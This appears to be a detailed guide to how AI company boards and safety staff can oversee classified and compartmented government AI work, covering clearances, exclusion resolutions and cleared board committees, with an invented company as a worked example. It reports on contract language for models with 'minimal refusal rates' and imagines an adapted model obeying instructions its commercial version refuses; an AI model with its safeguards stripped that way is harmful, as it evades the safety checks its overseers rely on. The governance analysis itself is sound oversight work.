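# How boards and safety teams at AI companies can oversee classified government projects

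## What a compartmented project is and who normally oversees an AI company

OpenAI, Google, SpaceX's xAI and other developers of large AI models now supply them to the US government for classified work, which involves information the government protects from disclosure for national security reasons. Federal security rules limit who at a company may know about that work. Company law and the companies' own charters require directors, safety staff and sometimes a nonprofit parent or a trust to supervise what the company does. These two sets of rules developed separately, and they conflict when people who are supposed to supervise the work aren't allowed to know about it.

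In a hypothetical case, a director of an AI company receives the board papers for a $150 million government contract. She can read the price, the term, the liability clauses and the number of engineers the company must supply, but the description of the work is in a classified annex. Although she holds a top secret clearance, the executive presenting the contract can't tell her what the model is for, because the government has approved him for this particular project and has not approved her. She can still vote on the contract, but only on the basis of its commercial terms and how far she trusts the executive.

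### Clearances and need-to-know

The government classifies information by how much harm a leak could do. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels: Confidential, if disclosure could damage national security; Secret, if it could cause serious damage; and Top Secret, if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Government officials make the original decision to classify information. A contractor's employees also mark documents, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for companies that handle classified information, they must base those markings on classified source material, a classification guide or the contract's security specification. An AI company therefore can't declassify a project to brief its board.

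Under the same manual, a person must meet three conditions before receiving classified information. They must have a personnel clearance, which is the government's finding that they may have information up to a stated level. They must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for an authorized task, a condition called need-to-know. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give someone access to all Top Secret information, and serving on the board is not in itself an authorized task.

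The company itself needs a facility clearance, which the manual calls an entity eligibility determination. Five security agencies grant and police these clearances: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Getting and keeping a facility clearance involves settling which directors need personnel clearances and which ones the board must bar by name from classified information, through a formal act called an exclusion resolution.

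The manual defines a "classified contract" as one that requires access to classified information to perform, even if every page of the contract is unclassified. A director may therefore read the whole contract and learn little from it. The definition also covers bids and precontract negotiations, so the restrictions already apply before anyone signs, when a board would normally ask its hardest questions.

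### What a compartment adds

The government considers those conditions too loose for some information, so it puts that information in a compartment. A clearance makes a person eligible for access, but someone with authority over the project must still add them to the access list. Insiders call a person on the list "read in". Compartmented projects are either sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, or special access programs (SAPs), which also cover weapons, technologies and operations. The distinction is partly one of naming, since AcqNotes, a reference site on defense acquisition, describes the SCI control systems as perhaps the best-known intelligence SAPs.

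The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves SAP protection for cases where a statute requires it, or where the threat to the information is exceptional and ordinary security isn't enough. It calls for keeping the number of people with access to a minimum. A candidate for access must have a valid need-to-know, hold the right clearance, meet the personnel security prerequisites, and be someone who will contribute to the program's execution or oversight.

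A director could cite that last word to argue for access. The Department almost certainly had its own officials and auditors in mind rather than a contractor's board, but the policy does not limit access to the people who do the technical work. The Department also has a procedure for giving auditors and inspectors the level of information their duties require without the detailed briefings. There is therefore precedent for giving overseers partial access, although nothing in the policy entitles a company director to it.

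The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out how a person gets access to a special access program (SAP). Someone already in the program nominates the candidate, and a designated official, the access approval authority, decides. The candidate signs a separate nondisclosure agreement for the program and accepts that they may be polygraphed at random. Contractors get access only to the information their contract covers, as specified in an attached security form (DD Form 254). For programs that the Department shares most narrowly, only the director of the responsible SAP office, that office's delegated staff or the program manager may approve a contractor.

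Only the government decides who is given access to a compartmented project, or "read in". In ordinary classified work, a cleared employee who holds a document decides day to day whether a cleared colleague needs it, but a compartment removes that discretion. A chief executive who is read in cannot read in the chair of the board, and a board with no member inside the program depends on someone else to nominate one for access.

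The Department arranges its programs in tiers, with umbrellas at the top, compartments under them, and sub-compartments under those. A person with access to one program normally also has access to the programs under it. For a company with several related projects, the tier at which a director gets access could therefore matter as much as whether she gets it at all.

SAPs also differ in how much the government admits about them:

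| Type of program | What an outsider may learn | Who in Congress normally has access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That it exists; the technologies, materials and techniques stay classified | Members of the defense and intelligence committees, within their committee's remit |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing, including whether it exists | The same members |
| Waived (an unacknowledged program with tighter reporting and access) | Nothing | Only each committee's chair, ranking member, staff directors and one security manager |

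The executive in the invented case could tell the director that an acknowledged program exists and that he can't discuss the details, but he would not be allowed to confirm that an unacknowledged program exists. The Department normally treats the security form for an acknowledged program as controlled but unclassified, while the form for an unacknowledged program can be classified. The Federation of American Scientists gives Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project, as an example of a program whose existence was once classified.

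Outside the company, congressional committees can oversee most special access programs (SAPs), but very few people in Congress are told about a waived program. Contractors may not give SAP material to members of Congress or congressional staff without approval from the director of the Pentagon's central SAP office. The Pentagon is also phasing the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which usually inspects contractors, out of SAP work by July 2029 and having its components name other security offices. Those offices check whether the contractor protects secrets, not whether the project is a wise or safe use of a model.

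### Who ordinarily supervises an AI company

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where by law the board of directors manages the business or directs its management. In practice, directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest contracts, set up committees and ask for reports. They rely on what executives and staff bring them and rarely see raw evidence.

Safety staff produce much of that evidence at an AI company. They test models before release for dangerous capabilities and unintended behavior. They also run the safety stack, the layers of protection around a deployed model: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse. Their advice can delay or narrow a release, though their formal power varies by company.

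Some AI companies have another layer of oversight above the board. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees elect members of its board. Google has neither and answers to the shareholders of its parent, Alphabet. A foundation or trust is usually furthest from the work, because information passes from staff to management to the board before reaching it. If the staff who know about a project are not allowed to describe it, every layer above them lacks that information.

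### Three kinds of classified AI work

How much goes missing depends on what the company is doing for the agency.

In the most widely reported arrangement, a company installs a model much like the one it sells elsewhere on a classified network. Uncleared safety staff can test the model before it is installed, so the board can still get a decent account of its capabilities. But they can't see the requests users make, the documents they feed in, or the decisions that follow. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deployment of this type, in which the company runs its own safety stack in the cloud and cleared researchers stay involved. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) An intermediary can leave the company further removed from the model's users. Claude reached classified users largely through Maven, a platform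 from the data company Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

Adapting a model for an agency makes oversight harder, because the version in service may differ from the one the staff tested. The best public evidence comes from The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Contract papers the outlet obtained through a lawsuit describe "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security uses and having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the document was an earlier draft, though no document in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

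The contract that OpenAI signed on February 27, 2026 has a heading about testing, evaluating and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The deal therefore seems to include some adaptation of the models, though the public can't see what kind. The hidden text may not be classified, since agencies also withhold text for commercial reasons. Useful questions for a director are whether the agency's version differs from the one the safety staff approved, and whether anyone tested it again after any changes. OpenAI has partly answered these by stating that it is not supplying models without safety training or with the "guardrails off".

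In joint research inside a compartment, company engineers and an agency develop something whose purpose, methods or results are available only to people read in to the compartment. The rules allow this. AcqNotes lists three functional categories of special access program (SAP), and one of them, the acquisition SAP, protects the research, development, testing and modification of new systems. The rest of the company may not know that the capability exists. An uncleared safety team has no earlier version to examine, and only someone inside the compartment can tell the board whether anybody ran a safety test. I know of no publicly confirmed example at an AI company.

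### Classified AI agreements up to late 2026

OpenAI prohibited military uses of its technology until 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) traces the tools now on classified networks to these prototypes. All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information, and the wording that the AI Now Institute reproduces shows that the government expects the companies to help it understand the risks of upcoming models.

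Little of this reached the public through the normal channels. Poulson, who has reported on an OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, points out that the Pentagon favors making AI awards through Other Transaction Agreements, which are exempt from disclosure on the federal spending website.

The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI tool permitted in classified settings before the 2026 deals, while TechSpot calls it one of the few. That changed on February 27, 2026, when OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks, hours after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on use. The Pentagon had also struck a deal with xAI. On March 2, OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement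 before using its services.

The Pentagon's broadest round of classified-network agreements with AI companies came on May 1, 2026. Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) adds Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's security grades for cloud systems. Level 6 handles information up to Secret, and Level 7 is for more highly classified data, though the Washington Examiner notes that its contents are not specified. Google's contract reportedly gives the company no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. More than 600 Google employees had asked the chief executive to refuse classified work.

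*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved tools for unclassified work on August 31. The Pentagon was meanwhile moving its classified AI work off Anthropic, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated on September 10 that the move was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that a federal appeals court upheld one of the two designations against Anthropic on September 25, and that the company asked for a rehearing on October 13. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described OpenAI's Pentagon work in terms of the three limits the company had announced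 in February: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

### Which work is known to be compartmented

All the network agreements above are publicly known to be classified, but none of the public accounts identifies a particular AI company's project as a SAP or as SCI. The closest is Oracle's statement, reported by Edwards, that its government cloud supports Top Secret and SAP environments. This shows that Oracle can host such work, but not whether any AI developer's model runs there.

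Other reports at most hint at compartmented work. OpenAI joined a team in a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, where its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions, but Bloomberg Government does not describe the project as compartmented. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August on secret safety measures that the White House was working out with AI companies, but "secret" in a headline may not refer to the classification level. Broadband Breakfast mentions voluntary model testing run by the NSA, which puts the companies in contact with an intelligence agency but does not show that their staff are read in to any compartmented project.

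The silence is weak evidence either way, because an unacknowledged program would produce it too. Compartmented use could also arise without a compartmented contract, if officials who are read in to a program use a commercial model on a suitable network while nobody at the company has access to that program. A board that asks only how many of the company's employees are read in would miss such use. Claude's reported use in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro shows how sensitive the work on a commercial model can be, although the reports do not establish whether that use was compartmented or what Anthropic's staff knew.

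## Deciding who must be cleared and who must be excluded

To decide on a facility clearance, the security agency reads the company's bylaws to work out who runs it. Each of those people then either gets a personnel clearance or is named in an exclusion resolution. A company that wants particular directors or safety staff to supervise classified work therefore needs to consider their titles and powers before it submits the paperwork.

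### Sponsorship and the three security officials

A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a sponsor, either the customer agency or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage. For Pentagon work, sponsors send their requests to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). DCSA's *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024) reports that the agency receives nearly 2,300 requests a year and rejects half of them. It also rejects more than 70 percent of the document packages companies submit.

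The package contains the company's charter and bylaws, its ownership records, recent board minutes and a list of its key management personnel. DCSA's *Facility Clearance (FCL) Orientation Handbook* (2021) gives a company 20 days from the agency's welcome email to submit the package and 45 days to submit background questionnaires for the people who need clearances.

Every company in the program must fill three security roles with people cleared at the level of the facility clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* puts the senior management official at the top. This is usually the chief executive, and DCSA identifies the person from the company's governing documents, so the company can't choose someone else. The senior management official appoints the other two officials in writing. The facility security officer manages the daily protection of classified information,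 and the insider threat program senior official looks for signs that someone inside the company may endanger that information. One employee can do both jobs. Everyone in these roles must be a US citizen, except in rare circumstances.

None of these jobs involves judging whether a model is safe to use. An AI company could fill all three and get its facility clearance without clearing anyone who works on safety.

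### Who goes on the list

Under § 117.7, the list of key management personnel must include the security officials and officials who hold a majority interest or stock in the company. It must also include anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence or decide matters affecting the company's management, operations or performance of classified contracts.

DCSA expects a corporation's list to include every director and officer. It can also add people the board never appointed if they have significant control. Its example is someone with authority to manage the daily operations of classified contracts. Its example of someone to leave off is a vice president of marketing who can't commit the company to anything and doesn't appear in the bylaws.

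A head of AI safety could fall on either side of that line. One who only gives advice looks much like the marketing executive. If she can order engineers to take a model off a classified network, DCSA has good grounds for listing her. Writing her position into the bylaws makes her listing almost certain, because DCSA tells companies to list every filled position that the bylaws identify. DCSA also reads governing documents for control "whether exercised or not", so an unused veto still counts. A company can keep its safety lead off the list by leaving her authority informal, but a chief executive can ignore an informal veto much more easily.

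Once the list is settled, the security agency decides whether each person needs a clearance or whether the board may exclude them. The regulation requires clearances only for the three security officials. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32 Volume 1* (2018), which contains DCSA's instructions, adds the chair of the board. DCSA's handbook extends the requirement to a vice chair who may have to stand in for the chair. If a board has no chair, a majority of the directors need clearances.

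When a board rotates its chair, DCSA must clear every director who could take a turn, but the company's own clearance waits only for the current chair. A board that wants more cleared directors could therefore adopt bylaws that rotate the chair among, for example, four named directors. DCSA would then have a reason to process all four, and processing the other three wouldn't delay the contract.

Otherwise, DCSA starts by assuming that directors can be excluded. It says that directors other than the chair typically lack the authority that would prevent exclusion, although this varies between companies and DCSA's representative makes the final decision. A director whose duties require classified information can still have a clearance. But management has a reason to prefer exclusion, because DCSA won't issue a final facility clearance until everyone it considers essential has a final personnel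 clearance. Each additional essential director adds a background check that could delay the work.

### What the board affirms when it excludes someone

The board must document each exclusion resolution and send the security agency a copy. In the standard text in § 117.7, the board affirms that a named person doesn't need classified information, won't have it and can be effectively kept from it. The board must also affirm that the person's role gives them no power to "adversely affect" the company's policies or practices "in the performance of classified contracts".

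The statements about access are easy to make truthfully about an uncleared director. The statement about adverse effect is harder, because even a director who would never interfere with a contract fails the test if her position would let her do so.

Official documents word the exclusion differently. In DCSA's 2021 sample resolution, the board resolves that the excluded people "shall not affect adversely" the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. Because this is a promise about conduct, a director with a veto might find it easier to accept than the wording in § 117.7, since she can keep the veto as long as she doesn't use it to affect that work adversely. But if she later votes to end a classified deployment, the chief executive could object that the board had promised she wouldn't. The sample also cites an older edition of the rules, so a company should start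 from the wording in § 117.7 and ask DCSA before using anything else.

The Defense Department's manual gives DCSA a third version, which has no clause about adverse effect. The test still applies, because the same manual makes it a condition for excluding someone.

### Whether someone with stop authority can be excluded

Suppose a company's head of safety, who has no clearance, can order engineers to shut down any deployed model. An agency is using one of the company's models in a classified operation, and she sees signs in the unclassified version that the model is unsafe. If she orders a shutdown, the agency loses the model mid-operation. The board may therefore not have been able to affirm truthfully that her position gave her no power to adversely affect the performance of classified contracts.

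On a broad reading it could not, because switching off what the government has paid for directly affects performance, and the agency would surely consider that effect adverse, whatever her reasons. DCSA's own example of an essential manager is a chief operating officer with direct control over the daily operations of classified contracts, and a safety lead who can halt those operations has some of that control.

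The clause is probably meant to do more than stop people from weakening the protection of secrets. In the notice that put the operating manual into the Code of Federal Regulations, the Defense Department described two separate dangers of foreign influence: unauthorized access to classified information, and harm to the performance of a classified contract. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's parallel rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 10.95.18 Key personnel*, uses "protection of classified information" in one of its exclusion texts and "performance of activities involving classified information" in the other. Regulators could have used the first wording to limit the clause in § 117.7 to protecting secrets, but they used "performance".

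A narrower reading is also possible, in which a decision about company policy is not an adverse effect. The excluded person must be unable to adversely affect the company's "policies or practices" in performing classified contracts. A board that adopts a rule against deploying untested models is setting the company's policy. The company can then perform its classified contracts properly under that policy, or decline contracts that are incompatible with it.

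The best argument for this reading starts with the reason people are on the list, which is their authority over the company's management or its classified work. If that authority were enough to prevent exclusion, the board could exclude almost nobody on the list. Yet the resolution's standard text provides for excluding directors, and DCSA expects companies to exclude most of them. The test must therefore require more than a director's ordinary share in the power to set policy, hire the chief executive and approve contracts.

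The rules also let companies give up classified work. Participation in the program is voluntary, and the Pentagon's standard security agreement allows either side to end it on 30 days' notice. A company can also ask the agency to terminate its facility clearance. In a corporation, the board, including its excluded members, would normally make that decision. This argument doesn't cover stopping work in the middle of a contract, when the company may still be obliged to the agency to finish it.

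The narrow reading is more convincing for directors who vote on company-wide rules, because no single director out of nine can impose such a rule and the rule doesn't single out classified contracts. The broad reading is more convincing for a person who can halt a particular classified deployment alone. A board would be unwise to sign the standard resolution for someone with that power unless DCSA had agreed to it.

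A safety lead who must approve every model before release is between these cases. Her refusal could delay a classified contract, but she would be applying the same test to every customer, before the agency came to depend on the model. A company could reasonably defend excluding her. The exclusion would be harder to defend if the contract promised a particular model by a set date, because her refusal would then put the company in breach.

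DCSA's handbook doesn't settle whether a safety lead with a veto can be excluded. Its examples are chief operating officers, corporate secretaries and marketing executives, whose powers look little like those of a safety lead. A company should also check the industrial security letters in which DCSA interprets the rules. Under § 117.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor can ask its security agency for an interpretation. The request should describe the power exactly, including who holds it, whether it covers models already in use and whether anyone can overrule it. If DCSA says the person can't be excluded, the company can seek a clearance for her, give the power over classified deployments to someone who has one, or turn her veto into a recommendation that the board votes on.

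An exclusion resolution that the board can truthfully sign bars the excluded person from classified information, but the standard text does not take away that person's vote. If management tells excluded directors to leave the room whenever the board votes on a classified contract, the directors should ask which rule requires it.

### Non-citizens, new appointees and partial exclusions

Under the Department of Defense manual, only US citizens are eligible for a clearance. A company with non-citizen directors can still get a facility clearance if foreign influence over it isn't too great, but its board must exclude those directors. They also must not be in a position to adversely affect the company's policies or practices in performing classified contracts. If a non-citizen director has a veto that would put them in that position, the company has to change the veto or give it to someone else,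 whereas it can try to get a clearance for a US citizen.

AI companies often recruit researchers and directors from abroad, so this could easily affect the board member who best understands how to test a model. The company must also report non-citizen directors on a federal form about foreign interests, including their citizenship, immigration status and whether the board has excluded them. The form also covers directors who work for or advise foreign organizations, and any foreign person with the power to control the election of directors, even if that person has never used it. This last item could matter for a trust with non-citizen trustees.

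When circumstances change, Section 117.9 allows a company to temporarily exclude someone who has just taken a job that requires a clearance, for example when the board hires a chief executive who doesn't have one yet. The facility security officer and the insider threat official can't be temporarily excluded. In the meantime, an employee cleared to the full level of the facility's clearance must be able to carry out the excluded person's security duties. The standard text for temporary exclusion omits the clause about adverse effect, which is sensible because a company couldn't truthfully affirm that its chief executive has no power over its contracts.

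A new chief executive can therefore run an AI company for a time without being allowed to know what its classified contracts involve. The regulation sets no fixed limit and leaves the security agency to give guidance on duration. The board should find out which cleared employee is covering the security duties, because that person may be the only senior one who can answer its questions. (Section 117.9 also refers readers to a paragraph of § 117.7 on permanent exclusions that doesn't exist. The text they need is in paragraph (c)(2).)

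A board can also exclude someone from only the higher level of classified information. If the company holds a Top Secret facility clearance and a director has a Secret clearance, the standard resolution bars her from Top Secret information. The adverse-effect clause then applies only to Top Secret contracts, so even on the broad reading she could keep a veto over Secret ones. This is useful for a company whose work is mostly at the Secret level.

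Both permanent exclusion resolutions in § 117.7 deal with clearance levels, and neither is written for a single compartmented project. So a director with a Top Secret clearance doesn't need one merely because she isn't read in to a project. She may know no more about the project than an excluded director does, but the board hasn't told the government that her position is limited. That alone makes a clearance worth having for a director who holds a veto, even if she never gets access to any compartment.

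### Two duties that a board can use

The regulation requires the senior management official to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations". The official is also accountable for the facility's management and operations and can't delegate that accountability to a subordinate. This person is usually the chief executive, whom the board can dismiss, so even a board with no other cleared member can hold one person responsible for knowing what classified work the company is doing.

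Uncleared directors can ask whether the chief executive knows what the company's classified work involves, even though they can't ask for the details. They could require the senior management official to sign a statement each quarter confirming that he or she has a current account of every classified operation at the company, including what the company's models are doing in it. Directors would learn something from a refusal. An official who hasn't been read in to one of the company's compartmented projects would have trouble signing, and could cite this requirement when asking the customer agency for access.

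The duty covers the company's own classified operations, so it may not extend to how government officials use a model on a government network after the company delivers it. The Defense Department's manual describes the company official with this duty mainly as someone who understands threats to classified information and acts on them. A chief executive could satisfy DCSA on this point while knowing little about how often the model makes mistakes. The duty is also owed to the government, so a board that wants the same assurance has to ask for it separately.

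The other useful duty comes from the company's annual self-inspection. At least once a year, the company must review its classified activity, its classified information and computer systems, its insider threat program and the general condition of its security. It must write a formal report. The senior management official then certifies to the security agency in writing that the inspection took place, that "other KMP have been briefed on the results" and that the company has taken appropriate corrective action. (KMP stands for key management personnel.)

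The requirement makes no exception for people the board has excluded. Excluded directors are still key management personnel, so on a plain reading they should also get the briefing, with anything classified left out. A director who has heard nothing about a self-inspection for more than a year has good reason to ask the chief executive for a copy of the latest certificate and the date of her own briefing. If she was not briefed but the certificate states that other key management personnel were, either the certificate is wrong or the company has interpreted the rule in a way it should explain to her.

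The briefing is about security, so an uncleared director won't learn from it whether a model is suitable for its task. But the inspection covers classified activity as well as locks and passwords, so she can reasonably ask how many classified contracts and systems the inspectors examined, how many they couldn't examine, and whether those numbers have changed since last year. The company can also have safety staff report on the same schedule. If the number of systems rose without a matching rise in safety reviews, that would be worth investigating, and she could spot it from the totals unless the totals are classified.

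### A worked example

Tarn AI, an invented company, wants a Top Secret facility clearance so that it can install and maintain its model on a Pentagon network. Of its nine directors, four have personnel clearances and two are not US citizens. A trust with five trustees elects five of the nine. The bylaws allow the director who chairs the safety committee to suspend any deployment on her own authority until the full board meets. Tarn's head of safety, an employee without a clearance, must approve each model before release.

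| Person | Clear or exclude? | Cost in authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the board, Top Secret | Clearance required | None |
| Chief executive and director, Top Secret | Clearance required, as senior management official | None, but must stay fully informed |
| Former defense official, Top Secret, elected by the trust | Clearance optional; may keep it if her duties require access | None |
| Retired engineer and director, Secret | May be excluded from Top Secret only | No Top Secret information; keeps her vote, and full authority over Secret contracts |
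| Chair of the safety committee, US citizen, uncleared, elected by the trust | Hard to exclude while she can suspend deployments alone | If excluded, probably loses that power over classified deployments |
| Two other uncleared US citizens, one elected by the trust | May be excluded | No classified information; keep their votes |
| Two non-citizens, both elected by the trust | Must be excluded | No classified information; keep their votes, but can't hold a lone veto over classified work |
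| Facility security officer and insider threat official, employees | Clearances required | None |
| Head of safety, employee, uncleared | Depends on whether DCSA lists her and how it regards her approval power | If excluded, may have to give up approval of models for classified use |

The facility clearance requires at least three people to hold clearances, or four if different employees fill the two security jobs that the chief executive appoints. Tarn could get the facility clearance quickly by excluding the other directors, as its management would probably suggest. For most of them, exclusion would only mean having no access to classified information. If Tarn had no chair, five of its nine directors would need Top Secret clearances, and only three have them.

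The chair of the safety committee is the difficult case because she can suspend deployments, including those under classified contracts. This power is in the bylaws, so DCSA will find it. Tarn could ask DCSA to accept the narrow reading, on the grounds that her suspension lasts only until the board meets and applies to every customer. It could also amend the bylaws so that the former defense official decides on suspensions of classified deployments, although that official may know less about AI models. Or it could seek a clearance for the safety chair and accept that the facility clearance may have to wait for hers. If Tarn plans to do classified work for years, a delay of some months would be worth accepting to keep the safety veto with the person the board chose for it.

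The two non-citizens don't have that option. If one of them were the board's only expert in testing models, Tarn could still give her every unclassified test result and let her draft the tests that apply to all deployments. It should not make her chair of the safety committee while the chair has sole power of suspension. A bylaw that rotated the board chair among all nine directors would also cause problems, because neither non-citizen could get the clearance the chair needs.

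The exclusions also change how much influence the trust has. Its chosen directors hold five of the nine seats, enough to win any vote they agree on, but only one of them is among the four directors with clearances. That director is one of three cleared to Top Secret, along with the chair and the chief executive, whom the trust did not elect. Clearing the safety chair to Top Secret would give the trust's directors two of the four places at that level. The security agency decides separately whether the trust itself needs a clearance or an exclusion.

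## Setting up a committee of cleared directors

Once directors hold clearances, the board still has to decide which of them will review classified work, what management must bring to them, and what they can do if they object. Some defense contractors handle this through a cleared committee, a group of directors who hold clearances and review classified work for the rest of the board. Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026) is a good model because the company amended it as recently as October 9 and because it states plainly what the committee may never see.

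### What Lockheed Martin's charter provides

The committee has at least three members, all directors with "appropriate security clearance credentials". They must be independent under New York Stock Exchange rules, and none may be an officer or employee. This excludes the chief executive, who usually knows more about the classified work than any other director. Three of the nine directors at Tarn AI, the invented company, are cleared to Top Secret, but one of them is the chief executive. Tarn would have to clear at least one more independent director before it could fill a committee like this for its Top Secret work.

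At least one member must also sit on the Audit Committee. The charter gives no reason, but a loss on a classified program eventually appears in the company's accounts, and someone who reviews those accounts should know what caused it. An AI company needs the same overlap with the committee that oversees model safety, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Otherwise, the directors who hear how a model behaves on a classified network may not know what the safety staff found in the commercial version.

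The board elects the committee's members and can remove any of them at any time. The charter doesn't require the board to give a reason, so a majority with no access to a project could remove the one director who keeps objecting to it. An AI company could require the board to record an unclassified reason for each removal.

The committee reviews the classified business's strategy, operations, finances and risk management, the security of its staff, networks and suppliers, and the results of government security inspections. When the committee reviews individual programs, its charter directs it to matters that create "material financial risk exposures". That wording might not cover a model that gives dangerous advice but costs the company little.

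The charter also makes the committee responsible for assessing the impact of artificial intelligence, autonomy and other emerging technologies on classified programs and customer requirements. For an aircraft manufacturer, that impact could range from a new competitor to unreliable targeting software. The committee could use this clause to demand a model's test results before the company builds the model into a weapon, but it doesn't have to. An AI company that borrows the wording should specify the evidence it wants, including tests of the version the agency actually uses, a list of changes since those tests, serious failures in service, and any objection from safety staff that management has not resolved.

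Lockheed Martin lets the committee investigate anything within its remit and pays for its advisers, but does not expressly give it authority to stop projects. The committee must report every action at the next board meeting, as far as classification allows, and the board may then revise those actions. If such a committee suspended a classified deployment and couldn't tell the other directors why, they could reverse the suspension after hearing only about the lost revenue.

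Matters that a statute or the charter reserves to the committee are an exception. An AI company's board could reserve suspensions of classified deployments to the committee for, say, 60 days, to leave time to negotiate with the agency or seek access for another director. The company's lawyers would need to check the wording against Delaware's rules on board committees.

The committee must meet at least twice a year, both with and without management. That may be enough for aircraft programs that run for decades, but an AI company can replace a model within months, so a version could enter and leave classified service between two meetings. Quarterly meetings would be a better minimum, with an extra meeting before a new or substantially altered model goes onto a classified network.

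### Cubic's looser version

A company can relax these terms considerably. The undated charter of the *Classified Business Oversight Committee* at Cubic, which sells defense and transportation systems, lets executives sit on the committee that oversees them.

| | Lockheed Martin | Cubic |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At least three independent directors | Directors, with executives allowed up to a third of the seats; an independent director is chair |
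| Clearances | Required | "May be necessary or desirable" |
| Quorum | None in the charter | A majority of members |
| Meetings | At least two a year | As often as the committee thinks necessary |
| Delegation | To subcommittees of one or more members | To members or a subcommittee |
| Reports to the board | Every action, at the next meeting, within classification limits | Regular reports from the chair |

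The rule on executives matters more when few people get access. A four-member committee under Cubic's charter could include one executive. If the government granted access to only two members, including the executive, half of the people informed about the project would be from management. The committee could also delegate its authority over the project to that executive alone, because the charter allows delegation to "members of the Committee" without requiring them to be directors.

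Cubic's charter sets broader criteria for which programs deserve attention. It calls for reviews of classified programs with "special operational or reputational risks" and for management reports on projects with significant performance risks. An AI company could combine this wording with Lockheed Martin's membership rules, but neither charter requires anyone to show the committee a safety test.

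### Getting a director into a compartment

Both companies warn that committee membership does not guarantee access to compartmented projects. Lockheed Martin acknowledges that access to some programs is limited and promises to request it from the government "as required to perform its duties". It adds that the committee is not obliged to "routinely acquire and maintain continuous access".

This arrangement is reasonable for a company with many programs and part-time directors, since a director who reviews a project once a year may not need access for the other eleven months. Its weakness is that the company promises only to request access, and someone has to realize that a request is needed. If the program is unacknowledged, committee members outside it won't know to ask.

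Before any particular project arises, an AI company's board could adopt an unclassified policy that the company will not accept compartmented work unless the customer agency agrees to give at least one member of the cleared committee access. Executives negotiating a secret contract would then have to ask the agency for that access, and could do so without first revealing the project to the board. Some agencies would refuse, and the company would lose that work to a competitor with no such policy. The board might therefore allow exceptions for an unmodified model that the company's safety staff have already tested. It should be much stricter about projects in which the company alters the model or develops a new capability.

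A director gets into a special access program the same way as anyone else: someone inside the program nominates them and the government approves. The committee should choose the candidate and ask management to seek access for them. If the committee doesn't know about the project, an executive who does must start the process under the board's policy.

The nominator has to explain in writing why the director needs access, and "She is on the board" is a weak reason. Since the Defense Department's policy allows access for oversight, a stronger one is that the committee's charter, written before the request, makes her responsible for reviewing tests of the model before the company delivers it. When she no longer needs access, security staff debrief her and remove her from the list, but she must still keep the secrets she learned. (Sensitive compartmented information has its own approval process,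 run by the intelligence agencies.)

The company should also raise the number of director slots while it is negotiating the contract, when the agency still wants something from it.

A director with access may still see only what the contract covers. For example, she might learn how the company adapted its model but not what officials do with its answers. If her task is to judge whether the model is safe for a particular use, the request for access should state that she needs to know the use.

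### Four members, a quorum of three and two slots

Suppose Tarn gets the chair of its safety committee cleared to Top Secret and the retired engineer's clearance raised to the same level. Tarn then has four directors for its cleared committee: these two, the former defense official, and the chair of the board, who we can assume is independent of management. The committee's charter sets the quorum at a majority, as Cubic's does, so three members must be present.

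An agency then asks Tarn to adapt a model for a special access program and agrees to give two directors access. The government reads in the safety chair and the former official. Weeks later, a test inside the program shows that the adapted model follows instructions that the commercial version refuses. The two directors want Tarn to run more tests before delivery.

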